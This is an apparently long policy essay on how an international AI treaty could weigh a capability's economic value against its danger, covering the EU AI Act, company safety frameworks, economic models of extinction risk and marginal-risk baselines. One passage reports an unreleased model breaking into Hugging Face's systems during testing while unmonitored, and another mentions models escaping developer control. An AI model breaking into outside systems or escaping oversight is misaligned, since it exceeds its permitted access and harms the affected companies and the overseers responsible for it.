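The other category is general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in it if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a page on the Commission's website with the law as of 27 July 2026. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, after considering the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. These include the model's size, training data and results in capability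 tests, but not its benefits.

Two of the seven criteria in Annex XIII concern how widely people use the model. If 10,000 European businesses registered to use it, the Commission would presume that it had a high impact on the EU's market. Annex XIII treats this wide use as a reason to classify the model, presumably because a fault in a popular model affects more people, whereas a rule that counted value would treat the benefit to those businesses as a reason not to. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it, but according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the Commission would consider whether the model still presents systemic risks, so evidence of its usefulness wouldn't help.

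One plausible reason for the difference is that a hiring tool has a single purpose, so the Commission can assess its benefits, while a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list all its benefits. Classification also imposes duties on the developer rather than a ban, so relatively little value is at stake. A treaty on general-purpose capabilities would face the same problem with benefits, which makes Article 51 the closer precedent. It is a good precedent if listing leads to audits or reporting, but a much weaker one if listing leads to a ban.

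Both rules are still law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended many parts of the Act but left Article 7, Article 51 and Annex XIII unchanged. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses, including Article 7, until 2 December 2027, so we don't yet know how the Commission will treat benefit in practice.

Economic benefits can also influence the vote on a change. If the Commission adds a high-risk use or changes the computing threshold, the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers have three months to object, which can be extended by another three. An objection from either stops the change. The law doesn't restrict the grounds for objecting, so either could still block a stricter threshold under Article 51 out of concern for lost benefits.

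### Acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, covers models with systemic risk. A developer that signs up may proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. To do this, it normally defines tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It adds a safety margin in case the tests miss something or the safeguards fail, and explains to the Commission's AI Office why the risks are acceptable.

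Benefits come up in the introductory principles, not in these measures. The principles encourage developers to find ways to reduce a danger while preserving useful abilities, such as preventing help with biological weapons without unduly weakening biomedical research. This roughly resembles tolerability, in that risk determines whether the developer may proceed and benefits influence how it makes the model safe.

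The experts who led the drafting of this chapter also faced the problem of an overly broad list. They had assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They suggested that the Commission update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. These changes would all measure danger more accurately without requiring anyone to estimate benefits.

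Under the Code, unlike in nuclear regulation, each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the measures don't stop it from considering benefits when it does so. Ziosi and colleagues note that Meta assesses benefits alongside risks in its 2025 safety framework, and that Anthropic's framework explicitly weighs the two in defining deployment standards. They also find that companies often leave out the safety margin.

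In American aviation, a government agency sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should ideally do the same for AI, because they have more legitimacy than the companies and the harm would fall largely on people outside those companies. Under a treaty, this task would belong to the conference of the parties. It should probably set the limit before anyone proposes listing a capability, while governments don't yet know whose companies the limit will affect.

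## Estimating the value and weighing it against the danger

A limit on acceptable risk decides the worst cases, but the conference still has to weigh value against danger for every capability below that limit. For this it needs to estimate the value that would be lost by restricting the capability, not the capability's total value. If AI synthesis planning is worth $10 billion a year to drug companies, and a licence would cost them $200 million of that in delays and paperwork, only the $200 million counts against the licence.

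The same reasoning applies to a ban. If chemists can plan the same syntheses by hand at greater expense, the loss from the ban is the extra expense plus the value of any syntheses they would no longer attempt. If the ban delays a drug by two years, patients lose only two years of access to it.

### A break-even test

A simple test compares the forgone value with the protection that a control provides. The control is worth having if

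*p* × *L* > *V* × *s* × *T*

where *p* is the amount by which the control lowers the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is the loss the catastrophe would cause, *V* is the capability's value per year, *s* is the share of that value forgone, and *T* is the number of years the control lasts. The left side is the expected loss that the control prevents, and the right side is the value it gives up.

If world output is $115 trillion a year and a capability contributes 1% of it, the capability is worth $1.15 trillion a year. If a licence removes 20% of this value for two years, the loss is $460 billion. If the catastrophe would destroy one year's world output, the licence breaks even when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.6%.

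Now suppose the capability contributes 10% of world output and a ban eliminates all of that output for two years. The forgone value is $23 trillion, so to pass the test the ban has to lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. If experts put that probability at 5% without a ban, no ban could pass, because removing the danger completely would lower it by only 5 points.

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 50, although the catastrophe is equally bad in both cases. Respectable economists could easily disagree by a factor of ten about a new technology's value, so a review committee can't get a decision just by plugging in the numbers. The test is more useful for finding out which disagreements matter. If experts think a control would lower the probability by 25 to 40 points, it passes on either set of economic assumptions, and nobody needs to settle the economics. If they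 think it would lower the probability by 1 to 3 points, the decision depends on the economics, and the committee should say so openly.

The conference's choice of control determines how much of a capability's value is lost. A licence that gave up 20% of the more valuable capability's value would have to lower the probability by 4 percentage points to be justified, compared with 20 for a ban. A duty to report that gave up a thousandth of the less valuable capability's value would have to lower it by only 0.002 points. For that capability, worth 1% of world output, replacing a licence that gives up 20% of the value with a ban gives up the other 80%, so the ban has to lower the probability by a further 1.6 points.

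### How long a control lasts and what it delays

The two years in these examples are optimistic. Finke finds that none of eight treaties and agreements on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, which would be natural models for an AI treaty, specifies conditions under which it ends because it has achieved its purpose. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would define when AI development can safely continue. Without a provision of this kind, the committee has no good reason to enter "two years" in the test.

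Some proposed controls would last far longer. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A 13-year control would raise the 0.4-point threshold to 2.6 points and the 20-point threshold to 130, which is impossible. A total ban on such a valuable capability could therefore never pass this test if the worst outcome is the loss of one year's output. Supporters of long delays have to argue, as most of them do, that the catastrophe would be much worse than that.

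The length of a control can also be a poor guide to how much danger it postpones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that in November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the postponement, but even a week would be a small fraction of the six-week delay.

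Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for its own research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if this practice continued throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waiting 60 to 90 days, as Anthropic's chief executive has proposed for the whole industry, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. All these figures are forecasts, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

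If the forecasts are even roughly right, the waiting period is a much better option. It restricts only one use of a new model, so little value is lost. Drafters should therefore ask how many days of danger a control postpones for each day of benefit it removes.

### Faster growth against a risk of extinction

The break-even test treats every dollar as equally valuable, however rich people already are. Most economists assume that extra money matters less as people get richer, and this assumption makes a large difference when the danger is extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses two models to show how.

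In the simpler model, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. For Americans, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2%, the threshold is five times, which Americans have already passed, so society should stop immediately. The answer therefore depends heavily on the risk figure, and Jones calls both figures "completely made up".

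How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on *risk aversion*, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, a society with a risk aversion of 1 should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk.

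In Jones's other model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. In return, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The highest acceptable risk is 35% when risk aversion is just above 1, but 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. The acceptable risk is so low at 2 because, in his equation, the future is worth 325 units of well-being without AI and about 342 with it. Faster growth makes the future only about 5% better, so it justifies at most about a 5% risk of extinction. Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1% at that level of risk aversion.

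If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risks would rise to 57%, 29% and 26.5%. They rise because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, while a second car adds little for someone who already has plenty. A committee estimating forgone value should therefore count lives and money separately. On Jones's reasoning, delaying a heart drug is a much stronger objection to a control than delaying a better video generator with the same revenue.

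However, Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. His 29% is the risk worth taking for the *total* benefit of a technology that doubles everyone's life expectancy. A treaty that licensed synthesis planners for two years would give up a tiny part of that benefit, so a delegate who cited the 29% against the licence would be confusing the value of the whole technology with the part lost to licensing.

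### Adopting a dangerous technology gradually

Most controls affect how fast people adopt a technology, not whether they ever do. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast to adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses. In the model, industries can switch to the technology one at a time, but some can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harmed students.

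Waiting has value in this model because people learn from it. At the start, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance, which falls to about 8% after 20 years. The industries that could do the least damage should therefore adopt first, while the others wait for more evidence.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would cost between one and five times the output of each affected industry, and that half the industries using the technology couldn't give it up. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

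In this model, a more valuable technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. And because its benefits keep growing, most of them lie far in the future, where a few years' delay hardly affects them. The result reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, so faster growth there is a reason to adopt sooner. High value is therefore an argument against a control only where value and danger don't grow together, and for general-purpose AI capabilities they often do.

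In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they keep the profits and bear only part of the damage. A regulator can improve the outcome by barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, while letting other industries use it. In a treaty, this would mean listing the capability with controls on particular uses and a date for reviewing them. The model offers less support for a cap on training, which would hold back the safer industries too.

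The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, which Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge may be wrong. If people learn mainly by using the technology, trying it early in a few industries would be worth more than waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can be best if rules prevent misuse. The figures of 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as recommendations, but the case for starting with the least dangerous uses doesn't depend on them.

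### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest argument against delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He considers only people alive now, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

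These percentages, like Jones's, compare launching superintelligence with never launching it. A treaty would more likely delay it, and then Bostrom's assumptions have much less extreme consequences. During a two-year delay, about 5% of people would die of ordinary causes. If an immediate launch carried a 20% risk of killing everyone, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced that risk to below about 16%. Many people who think the risk is 20% would expect two years of safety research to reduce it by at least that much.

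In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates the best delay before launch for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk halves each year, the best delay is 2.6 years, because each year of waiting removes more of the risk. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, since waiting achieves almost nothing. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is more than nine years. Valuing distant years of life less lengthens most of these delays. At a discount rate of 3% a year, for example, the eight-month delay becomes 2.6 years.

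He also argues that a pause is most useful after developers have built a system but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. This favours controls on deployment over limits on training. The argument is reasonable if developers can keep the finished system contained, but otherwise it is dangerous.

The break-even test assumes that a control lowers the probability of catastrophe, but Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause might not. It might move development to less cooperative states or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ended. An international ban could also become permanent by inertia. Bostrom does see some promise in a limited agreement under which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking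 that their biggest AI centres were idle. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Extinction, future people and who bears the loss

One objection to all these calculations is that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths, because it leaves no survivors to rebuild. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He concedes that many people disagree, and that their view could justify accepting less risk.

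Even without this adjustment, the possibility of extinction greatly changes the break-even test. In the earlier malaria example, a two-year delay to the drug leads to 100,000 more deaths, or one in 80,000 of the 8 billion people alive. Counting lives alone, a control that caused this delay would break even if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 80,000. If the worst outcome were an attack that killed 5,000 people, the same control could never break even. A committee therefore has to decide which catastrophe it is discussing before it can say anything useful about value. It also has to acknowledge that nobody can reliably tell a reduction of one in 80,000 from no reduction.

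Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, and Bostrom deliberately leaves them out. Jones finds that giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, when he lowers his discount rate, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

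That 91% figure assumes the choice is between developing AI now and never developing it. If humanity could develop the same medicine safely 20 years later, later generations would still get nearly all of the benefit, and most of the loss from waiting would fall on people alive today. Concern for future people would then be a strong reason to wait.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of the paper replied that concern for existing people could be one part of a fuller ethics, and agreed that people also don't want the world to end. This seems a fair description of what the paper can contribute. Haggstrom, by contrast, regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he worries that AI may kill him before he is 65.

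The calculations also don't show who bears the loss. On Bostrom's reasoning, someone with five years to live should accept up to an 80% risk of immediate death to gain another 20 years, while someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25% for the same gain. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. Jones similarly finds that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble on faster growth. Both assume the benefits reach these groups, which is far from certain for people in poorer countries. A total in dollars also gives little weight to people with little money. The committee should report which groups would lose from a control, and how much, alongside the total.

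### Measured gains and forecasts

None of these economic models measures what AI has already added to output. Jones deliberately chose a generous growth rate, 10%. He mentions that people already use AI to study proteins, discover drugs and evaluate images, but he doesn't estimate what that work is worth. Bostrom gets 1,400 years by assuming that superintelligence could lower everyone's death rate to that of healthy young adults today.

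Acemoglu and Lensman base their growth rates on a 2023 forecast by Chui and colleagues, who expected AI and other automation to add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to annual growth in the United States until 2040. The same boost to world growth would raise world output by between $0.7 trillion and $4.1 trillion after one year. The top of this range is six times the bottom, and both figures cover every use of AI and some technology that isn't AI, so they are of very little use for estimating the value of one listed capability. About three years of the forecast period have now passed, so economists can begin to compare the forecast with actual growth, though they would still have to separate the effect of AI from everything else. Acemoglu and Lensman call for careful measurement of AI's costs and benefits.

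Gains from AI are usually measured first on a particular task. A drug company might find that its chemists plan a synthesis in 15 days with AI instead of 20. That is good evidence that AI saves five days, but the saved time increases output only if the chemists use it productively. It leads to a scientific benefit only if they find molecules they would otherwise have missed, and to a medical benefit only if those molecules work in patients. Bostrom, who is optimistic about AI and medicine, doubts that systems just short of human-level general intelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. If trials are the bottleneck, a brief control on the synthesis planner might delay very few medicines.

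A committee has to rely on forecasts more for some controls than for others. For a two-year licence on an existing tool, it can ask companies what the tool saves them now and how much of that saving they would lose under the licence. For a ban on training new models, it has no savings to measure yet. The committee should label such an estimate as a forecast and give it as a range, even if the range is too wide to settle the argument.

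## Choosing the baseline: marginal risk

A committee has to judge the danger of a synthesis planner against a baseline, because people could make nerve agents before anyone built such a system and some of the danger would remain without it. *Absolute risk* is the whole chance of an attack when people can use the planner. *Marginal risk* is the part the planner adds to a stated baseline. The choice of baseline can decide whether the planner is listed, even when everyone agrees on the evidence.

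### One planner, four baselines

Suppose an untrained group trying to make a nerve agent has a 4% chance of success with a new planner. The table gives invented figures for the same group's chance with other tools.

| Baseline | Chance of success with the baseline tools | Added by the new planner |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 3.0 points |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 1.4% | 2.6 points |
| The developer's previous planner | 3.4% | 0.6 points |
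| A competitor's planner | 3.9% | 0.1 points |

If the treaty lists anything that adds at least 1 percentage point, the conference lists this planner under the first two baselines but not under the other two. Chemists who accept every number in the table could still disagree about whether to list the planner if they use different baselines.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe all four baselines and a comparison between a model and a human doing the same task. They think marginal risk is a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data for estimating absolute risk. To estimate marginal risk, researchers can give one group of volunteers a planner and another a search engine, and see which group gets further.

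Each baseline measures something different. A comparison with no AI, or with the AI of an earlier year, shows how much AI has changed the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses this kind of baseline for new biological and chemical weapons, and gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example. A comparison with the previous model shows what one release changes. A comparison with a competitor shows what would happen if one company withdrew its product and the others kept theirs available, which is much less useful for a treaty than for that company.

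### How marginal risk entered AI policy

The idea gained ground in a dispute about open models, whose weights anyone can download. In October 2023, researchers at MIT found that such models could give a malicious user information that would help to create a pandemic. Their main recommendation to policymakers amounted to a ban on open models, but they hadn't checked how much of the information was already on the internet. Later studies by the research institute RAND and by OpenAI did check, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

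Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, in six steps, a method that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed to prevent this kind of mistake. The analyst first specifies the threat and who poses it, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then estimates the marginal risk compared with both closed models and older technology such as web search. Finally, the analyst asks how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

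They applied the method in early 2024 and found that open models added little risk in automated detection of software vulnerabilities, where defenders could use AI too. For fake sexual images of real people, the added risk was considerable and good defences seemed hard to build. They warned that a low marginal risk today doesn't show that the risk will stay low.

The finding on vulnerabilities is now badly out of date as a guide to AI in general. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing the individual steps. This shows how quickly the tools in a baseline can change, though it doesn't measure the marginal risk of open models, because Astra is closed.

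The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also studied open weights in 2024. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* concluded that models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether openness added more risk or more benefit. It expected openness to increase both. It mentioned plans with set dates for reviewing the evidence as one way to manage this uncertainty. A treaty that lists capabilities by marginal risk needs such dates for the capabilities it leaves off as well as for those it lists.

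### How value enters through the baseline

Like any threshold above zero, a rule based on marginal risk counts benefits implicitly, even though it appears to concern only danger. The conference tolerates an added risk below 1 point because it thinks so small an increase doesn't justify losing medicines.

Marginal risk is a good baseline because a control that doesn't reduce risk gives up benefits for nothing. If a terrorist group can get an equally good planner from a supplier beyond the treaty's reach, a licence delays medicines without stopping the group. The break-even test already reflects this, since it counts only how much a control lowers the probability of a catastrophe. An absolute risk of 4% is a reason to worry, but the conference can't infer from it what a control would achieve.

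Safeguards can also be expensive. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. A company that spends this much on a safeguard will want to know whether it makes people safer.

An assessment has to measure a capability's benefits against the same baseline as its risks. Suppose a developer argues that its planner adds almost no risk, because a competitor's does the same job, and that the planner is worth $10 billion a year to drug companies. The developer is comparing marginal risk with total benefit. If terrorists can switch to the competitor's planner, so can drug companies, and withdrawing the developer's planner would cost them far less than $10 billion.

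But the two figures needn't shrink by the same amount. A drug company employs people who know every planner on the market, while a terrorist group may have heard of only the most famous one. Controlling that planner could then stop some attackers with little harm to medicine. So the existence of a substitute is a weaker argument against control than it seems.

### Companies that measure themselves against competitors

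By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six they identified were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company with such a clause may weaken its own safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

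The clauses set very different baselines. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with existing tools in general, which could include a competitor's model. Meta went furthest in its 2025 framework, under which a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would reach that level, because the catastrophe could happen with the other one.

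A company has to make three judgements to lower its safeguards without raising the total risk, and Williams and colleagues explain why each judgement is difficult.

- **The competitor's model really has the dangerous ability.** Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.
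- **The competitor's safeguards are weaker.** Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't see all of them by using the model. Two companies may also get equal protection from different methods.
- **Weakening one's own safeguards would add no meaningful risk.** For misuse, this requires attackers to know about the competitor's model, to be able to switch to it easily, and to gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

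The third judgement is even less plausible for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second careless chatbot exposes more patients. The same is true of models that might escape their developers' control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, a second with the same chance roughly doubles the danger. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in would have been just as harmful if a competitor had also been careless.

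### The frameworks in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still compares the company's models with others. It describes the risk added by a release as "likely low" if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. The company may also accept weaker protection for a model's weights if it matches what others do, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The second condition explicitly counts benefits. For models that could speed up AI research, the listed considerations for judging a release don't include competitors' models, which makes sense if the main fear is loss of control.

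OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows weaker safeguards only after the company has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released or developed a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The framework also contains something close to a listing rule, under which OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A capability that only repeats an existing danger would fail this test, however great the danger. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but still applied it to Astra in September.

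Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. It describes the previous version as a promise to reduce the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise unconditionally to follow those recommendations. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet.

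The change was a smaller break with the past than it sounds, since earlier versions had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published alongside the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considers it better to be honest about such limits than to retain promises a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

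Anthropic's rules for using the marginal-risk argument are worth copying. If the company believes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve. A treaty could similarly require any state that opposes listing a capability because the marginal risk is low to name its baseline, show its evidence and state the absolute risk.

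### The charge that it undermines cooperation

Critics object that marginal risk lets each developer justify continuing by saying, truthfully, that stopping alone would achieve little, so nobody stops. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible company can end up setting the standard for the whole industry. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

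Other industries do use comparisons, but usually with a better baseline. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A new railway therefore has to be as safe as a good existing one, and standards rise as railways improve. If a company instead compares itself with a careless competitor, standards fall whenever a competitor behaves worse.

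Comparison can support cooperation if companies promise to do more when others do more. Anthropic has made a few such promises. For example, if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it has promised to match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay its own work if necessary. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitors have met that standard. A treaty with inspections could supply that information.

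### How small increases add up

A baseline that moves with each release can also let a large increase in risk go unlisted if it happens in small steps. Suppose the treaty lists a planner only if it adds at least 1 percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, compared with the previous planner. If ten successive planners each add 0.6 points, the conference lists none of them, even though the chance rises from 1% to 7%. It would have listed a single planner that added all 6 points.

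This can happen without bad faith, but the rule also rewards developers who act in bad faith. A developer with a planner that adds 3 points could avoid the list by releasing it as five updates of 0.6 points each. Several companies releasing models in the same year would reach the same total sooner. Williams and colleagues compare the process to a frog failing to notice the water heating up, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep".

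A fixed baseline prevents this. Compared with the tools of 2023, the first planner in the series adds 0.6 points and the second adds 1.2, so the conference lists the capability when the second appears. An upper limit on total risk would also catch the increase eventually, though possibly much later.

Fixed baselines do become outdated. In 2035, a comparison with 2023 would attribute to a new planner everything that older planners on millions of hard drives could already do. The conference might then impose an expensive licence that prevented almost nothing. Drafters can avoid the problems of fixed and updated baselines by using both. The conference should use the fixed one to decide whether a capability is dangerous enough to list, since the danger is real however gradually it arrived. It should use the updated one to choose the control, because it then needs to know what difference the control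 would make. A planner that adds little to what is freely available might be listed under the fixed baseline but need only a reporting duty under the updated one.

### What changes when a treaty binds every supplier

It makes sense for a company to take competitors' behaviour as given, because it can decide only about its own models. Treaty members can change that behaviour, so they need a different baseline.

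Suppose companies in three member states sell equally good planners, and that together these raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 4%. If one company withdraws its planner, attackers use another and the chance stays at 4%, so each planner has a marginal risk of zero. But if all three companies withdraw their planners, the chance falls back to 1%. A committee that examined one product at a time would find no reason to list any of them, and would miss the 3-point increase they cause together.

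Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some countries hold all the owners liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death they caused together.

The treaty's criteria should therefore compare a world in which every member applies the control with a world in which none does. A substitute belongs in the baseline only if attackers could still get it after every member had complied. The fact that companies in other member states already offer a capability is therefore no argument against controlling it, since the treaty would bind them too. Google DeepMind says that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. This gives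 a company reason to hesitate to act alone, but also gives governments reason to bind all the companies at once.

Membership also makes the comparison more accurate. A developer has to guess at its competitors' abilities and safeguards, whereas a review committee could test models from several countries in the same way and keep the results confidential. The committee would still have to judge how attackers behave, because it can't learn that by inspecting models.

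The argument still applies to suppliers outside the treaty. If a company in a non-member state sells an equally good planner, a control on members might lower the attacker's chance by only half a percentage point, because it stops only attackers who don't know about the outside supplier or can't use it. The conference should consider this when it chooses the control, but it should be reluctant to let outside supply decide whether a capability is listed, since one state that refused to join could then keep a capability off the list for everybody.

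### Weights that anyone can download

Released weights are harder to deal with than a foreign company because nobody can recall them. Once a capable planner can be downloaded, every up-to-date baseline should include it.

The effect of a treaty that controlled only closed models would depend on how far open models lag behind them. The lag may differ between abilities, so the committee should estimate it for the listed ability instead of relying on general test scores.

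If open planners were six months behind closed ones, for example, a licence on the closed ones would work for about six months. Even a short delay can be worth having. If the listed capability were finding software vulnerabilities, companies could use the time to repair their products. The licence would also hold drug companies back less once they could download an open planner. By then it would protect very little, so the conference should review it as soon as an open model reaches the listed ability instead of waiting for a fixed date.

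A treaty could also restrict the release of model weights. If every member stopped releasing weights for a listed capability, the gap would widen until an outsider could train a comparable model. This restriction would remove more value than licensing closed models, because it would affect researchers who need the weights and poorer states that rely on open models for access.

Members can prevent most of the 3 points of added risk before anyone releases a planner's weights, but only a small part of it afterwards. If open models were only months behind, a capability could easily become downloadable between two annual meetings of the conference. A treaty that relies on marginal risk therefore needs a way to delay the release of weights while the review committee examines the capability.

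## Choosing the stage at which value is considered

A review committee that has measured a capability's danger against the right baselines can tell the conference how much a control would help. Drafters must still decide when evidence about economic value may enter the process. Two older chemical treaties offer working designs. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a chemical's usefulness helps determine which of three lists it goes on. Under the Stockholm Convention, experts judge the danger first and collect evidence about usefulness only if the danger calls for global action.

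### Sorting chemicals by danger and use

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. The lists, called schedules, determine what states must report and where inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) go. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains the guidelines for adding a chemical to a schedule. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the controls for Schedule 1 in *Part VI*, Schedule 2 in *Part VII* and Schedule 3 in *Part VIII*.

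| | Danger | Usefulness | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past use as a weapon, or high potential for it | Little or no peaceful use | Research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes only; at most 1 tonne per country; systematic inspection |
| Schedule 2 | Significant risk, as a weapon or as an ingredient of one | No large-scale commercial production | Sites declare amounts above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical; inspection above ten times that amount; trade only between members |
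| Schedule 3 | Past use as a weapon, or some risk of it | Possible large-scale commercial production | Sites declare production above 30 tonnes; random inspection above 200 tonnes; exports to non-members need a certificate of use |

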